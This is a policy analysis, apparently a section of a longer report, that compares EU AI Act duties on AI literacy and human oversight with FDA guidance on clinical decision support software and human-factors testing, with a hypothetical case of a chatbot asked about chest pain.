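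Neither version of the rule required a test. Under the old version, a regulator could have argued that a doctor who accepted every AI suggestion lacked a "sufficient" level of literacy. Now a hospital could probably comply by running a suitable course, even if the course didn't make its doctors any better at spotting errors. A shared standard may still emerge, because the European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. A stricter duty would have been hard to enforce, because existing literacy tests barely measure whether people can judge a particular answer.

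The duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI for the organisation, not patients. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended text, defines AI literacy more broadly, as something "affected persons" should also have, which would include patients. A hospital must consider its patients when deciding what its staff need to know, but it doesn't have to teach the patients. Someone who uses a chatbot for personal reasons is not a deployer and has no duties either.

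### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. A medical AI system can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

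Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. They must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output correctly, overriding it and stopping it. Providers must also enable the people in charge to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision.

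Awareness is a modest goal. The doctors in the Lahore trial had learned that AI can be wrong, but errors planted in its output still lowered their scores. A provider might try to meet this part of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, but a regulator could object that the oversight as a whole must be effective.

Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. Authority and support matter as much as knowledge. A junior doctor who needs a senior colleague's permission to overrule the software, or who has 30 seconds per scan, can't oversee it well however skilled she is.

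The hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This is the closest the three articles come to addressing users who leave out important facts, but it seems written more for data sets than for what a doctor types into a chat window.

The Act doesn't define "necessary" competence. The amended text requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could define it. The draft guidelines described in Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) instead cover transparency and the classification of high-risk systems.

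### When the high-risk duties apply

The Omnibus also postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A hospital that breaches Article 26 once the duties apply risks a fine. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum for most such breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

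Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy an X-ray reader in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the same model was on sale before August 2028 and hasn't changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

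The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection. It can then limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the design duty in Article 14. It cannot limit Article 26, so a hospital would still have to find competent staff even if the design duty for a medical device were reduced.

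### How the FDA separates devices from other software

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software is excluded. It is not binding, but companies use it to work out whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, lists four criteria, all of which software must meet to be excluded.

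| What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Software that highlights abnormalities in a scan |
| Work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Software that detects an irregular heartbeat from the raw ECG trace |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take |
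| Let the professional review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them | A ranked list of depression treatments without the full studies behind it |

The image-reading systems in the mammogram, X-ray and colonoscopy studies fail the first criterion, so they are devices. The last two criteria matter most for text-based software, such as an LLM that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes.

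The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling explain in plain language how the system reaches its recommendations, what data it was built on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected information about the patient.

Under this criterion, the guidance distinguishes the two kinds of automation bias that Skitka counted in her flight simulator: following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that this bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, therefore still counts as a device.

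This reasoning is sound for urgent decisions but optimistic about others. A doctor who could review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, or may review it and still be persuaded when the recommendation is wrong. According to the guidance, developers "may need" to do usability testing in some cases to check whether their software meets the criterion. In other cases, a company can rely on its disclosures without showing that doctors catch errors.

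Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. But under other policies, the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for some low-risk products, including certain apps and wellness products.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the changes as more permissive and notes that the agency made them without asking for public comment.

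The most important change concerns software that gives a single, specific output instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was treated as a device. This software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the others are highly improbable.

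In that example, the software itself presumably determines that the alternatives are improbable. If it is wrong, the doctor gets a single confident diagnosis without the alternatives when she most needs them.

The FDA took a similar approach to risk scores. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now avoid enforcement, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't make clear where the line between them falls.

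The new version also asks for less detail about how the software works and warns against overloading doctors with information. This could help, because doctors are more likely to read a short explanation, but a shorter explanation could also leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion. The agency put it under the fourth instead, so it still affects which software is exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that highly automated or urgent software would have counted as a device either way.

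### What human-factors testing asks for

Companies whose software is a medical device may also have to test how people use it. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a 2016 FDA guidance document, describes the method. A use error happens when a user does something the maker didn't expect, or fails to do something, and the result causes or could cause harm and isn't due to device failure alone. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all.

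The company first works out which use errors are likely and how serious they would be. It then changes the design to prevent them, which the guidance recommends over adding warnings or training. Finally, it gives representative users the same training that real users would get and has them carry out the critical tasks with the finished product in realistic conditions. Researchers watch for errors and near misses, then interview the participants to find out why these happened. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, so a product for nurses and patients needs at least 30.

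Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If 10% of users would make a particular error, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79%. For an error that 5% would make, the chance is 54%.

The method would suit symptom chatbots well. Describing chest pain fully enough for the chatbot to recognise an emergency is plausibly a critical task, and a participant who left out the pain in her arm would have made a use error. Designers could then change the chatbot, for example by having it ask where the pain spreads.

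Over-reliance fits these rules less neatly, because a person who follows wrong advice is using the product as the maker expected, and the product made the first mistake. The test can't reveal over-reliance if the software gives only correct advice, so a company would have to plant errors, as the Lahore researchers did.

A related rule in EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and take account of the intended users' knowledge, experience and training. For a health app, this rule may protect patients more than Article 4 does, because it starts from the skills users actually have.

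### A chatbot asked about chest pain

Suppose a man has had pressure in his chest for an hour and asks a general chatbot whether it is heartburn. Its maker sells it for writing, coding and everyday questions, and says it is not for diagnosis.

In the EU, the rules that apply depend largely on the chatbot's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the company keeps to a general purpose, the chatbot is probably neither a medical device nor a triage system, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply. Article 4 covers the company's staff but not the man. The company must make clear to him that he is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. If the company also made the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

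If his GP asks the same question on his behalf, her practice is a deployer and must support her AI literacy, but Article 26 still doesn't apply. A hospital that officially adopts the chatbot to triage emergency patients changes its purpose, and so can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet Article 14 from December 2027. The chatbot company would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the European Union's amendments exempt it if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The hospital would then have to meet the provider's duties without that help, although it knows less about the model than the company does.

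The US rules also depend on what the maker intends. The decision-support exemption doesn't cover advice to the man at home, but a company that offers a general chatbot and disclaims diagnosis can argue that it isn't selling a medical device. Under the guidance, software that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG findings and cardiac enzyme results is a device, because its output is specific and the decision is urgent. Yet a doctor could get the same kind of answer by typing those results into a general chatbot that nobody has tested for that task.

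| User and tool | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Man at home, general chatbot | He must know it is an AI; no duty concerns his competence | Device rules apply only if the maker intends a medical use |
| GP, general chatbot | The practice must support her AI literacy | Device rules as above; the FDA sets no literacy duty |
| Hospital doctor, purpose-built heart attack alert | Article 4 now; Articles 14 and 26 from August 2028 if the alert is a high-risk device | Regulated device, with human-factors testing where use errors could cause serious harm |
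| Man at home, purpose-built symptom app | Article 14 from August 2028 if the app is a high-risk device; Article 26 doesn't bind him | Device; the FDA may choose not to enforce if the risk is low |

The FDA may change its approach. On 18 August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that some users may not recognise wrong output and may be harmed by relying on it. The agency also asks whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. If it decides it doesn't, companies will find it harder to avoid regulation with a disclaimer.

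National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes another idea in the paper, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The AI would first answer test cases and then have to show competence in a clinical setting. This would place more of the responsibility for competence on the product. Given the Oxford trial's results, the clinical part would have to include real users.

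The paper creates no new requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, has said the aim is formal guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of submissions.

### Whether human oversight is a real safeguard

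Supporters of human oversight argue that a trained person can catch errors that no company foresaw. Sarah Sterz and colleagues defend this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), arguing that oversight is effective when the person has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On their account, the first step when oversight fails is to find out which condition was missing.

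Industry also supports oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to make clinician oversight, patient safety and practicality central to its rules. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which have an interest in leaving final responsibility with doctors, but the argument still has merit. Doctors often know things that the software doesn't, as the radiologists with access to the clinical history did, and National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that they may be better placed than patients to recognise a questionable answer.

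Ben Green argues the opposite in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He wrote about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice, but the argument also applies to hospitals.

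Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The criticism that these rules shift blame onto doctors applies more to the US rules than to the European ones. Article 26 requires the hospital to give doctors authority and support as well as training. A hospital could still blame a doctor who had completed its training, but she could reply that it gave her no time to check the tool's advice. In the US, a company's exemption depends on the doctor's supposed ability to review the advice. If she misses an error, the company can argue that she was never meant to rely on that advice.

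The Lahore results partly support both sides. Doctors still got roughly half of the vignettes with planted errors right, so their involvement was useful. But they were unreliable even though they met most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Oversight therefore seems defensible as one safeguard among several, but a poor reason to leave out the others. The man at home lacks even that limited protection, because he needs the chatbot's help and is the only person overseeing it.

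Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital could collect such evidence with a fairly small test. If 15 of its doctors each saw four planted errors among correct recommendations and caught 54 of the 60, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 80% to 95%, or somewhat wider because answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's decision-support guidance expressly requires a test like this.
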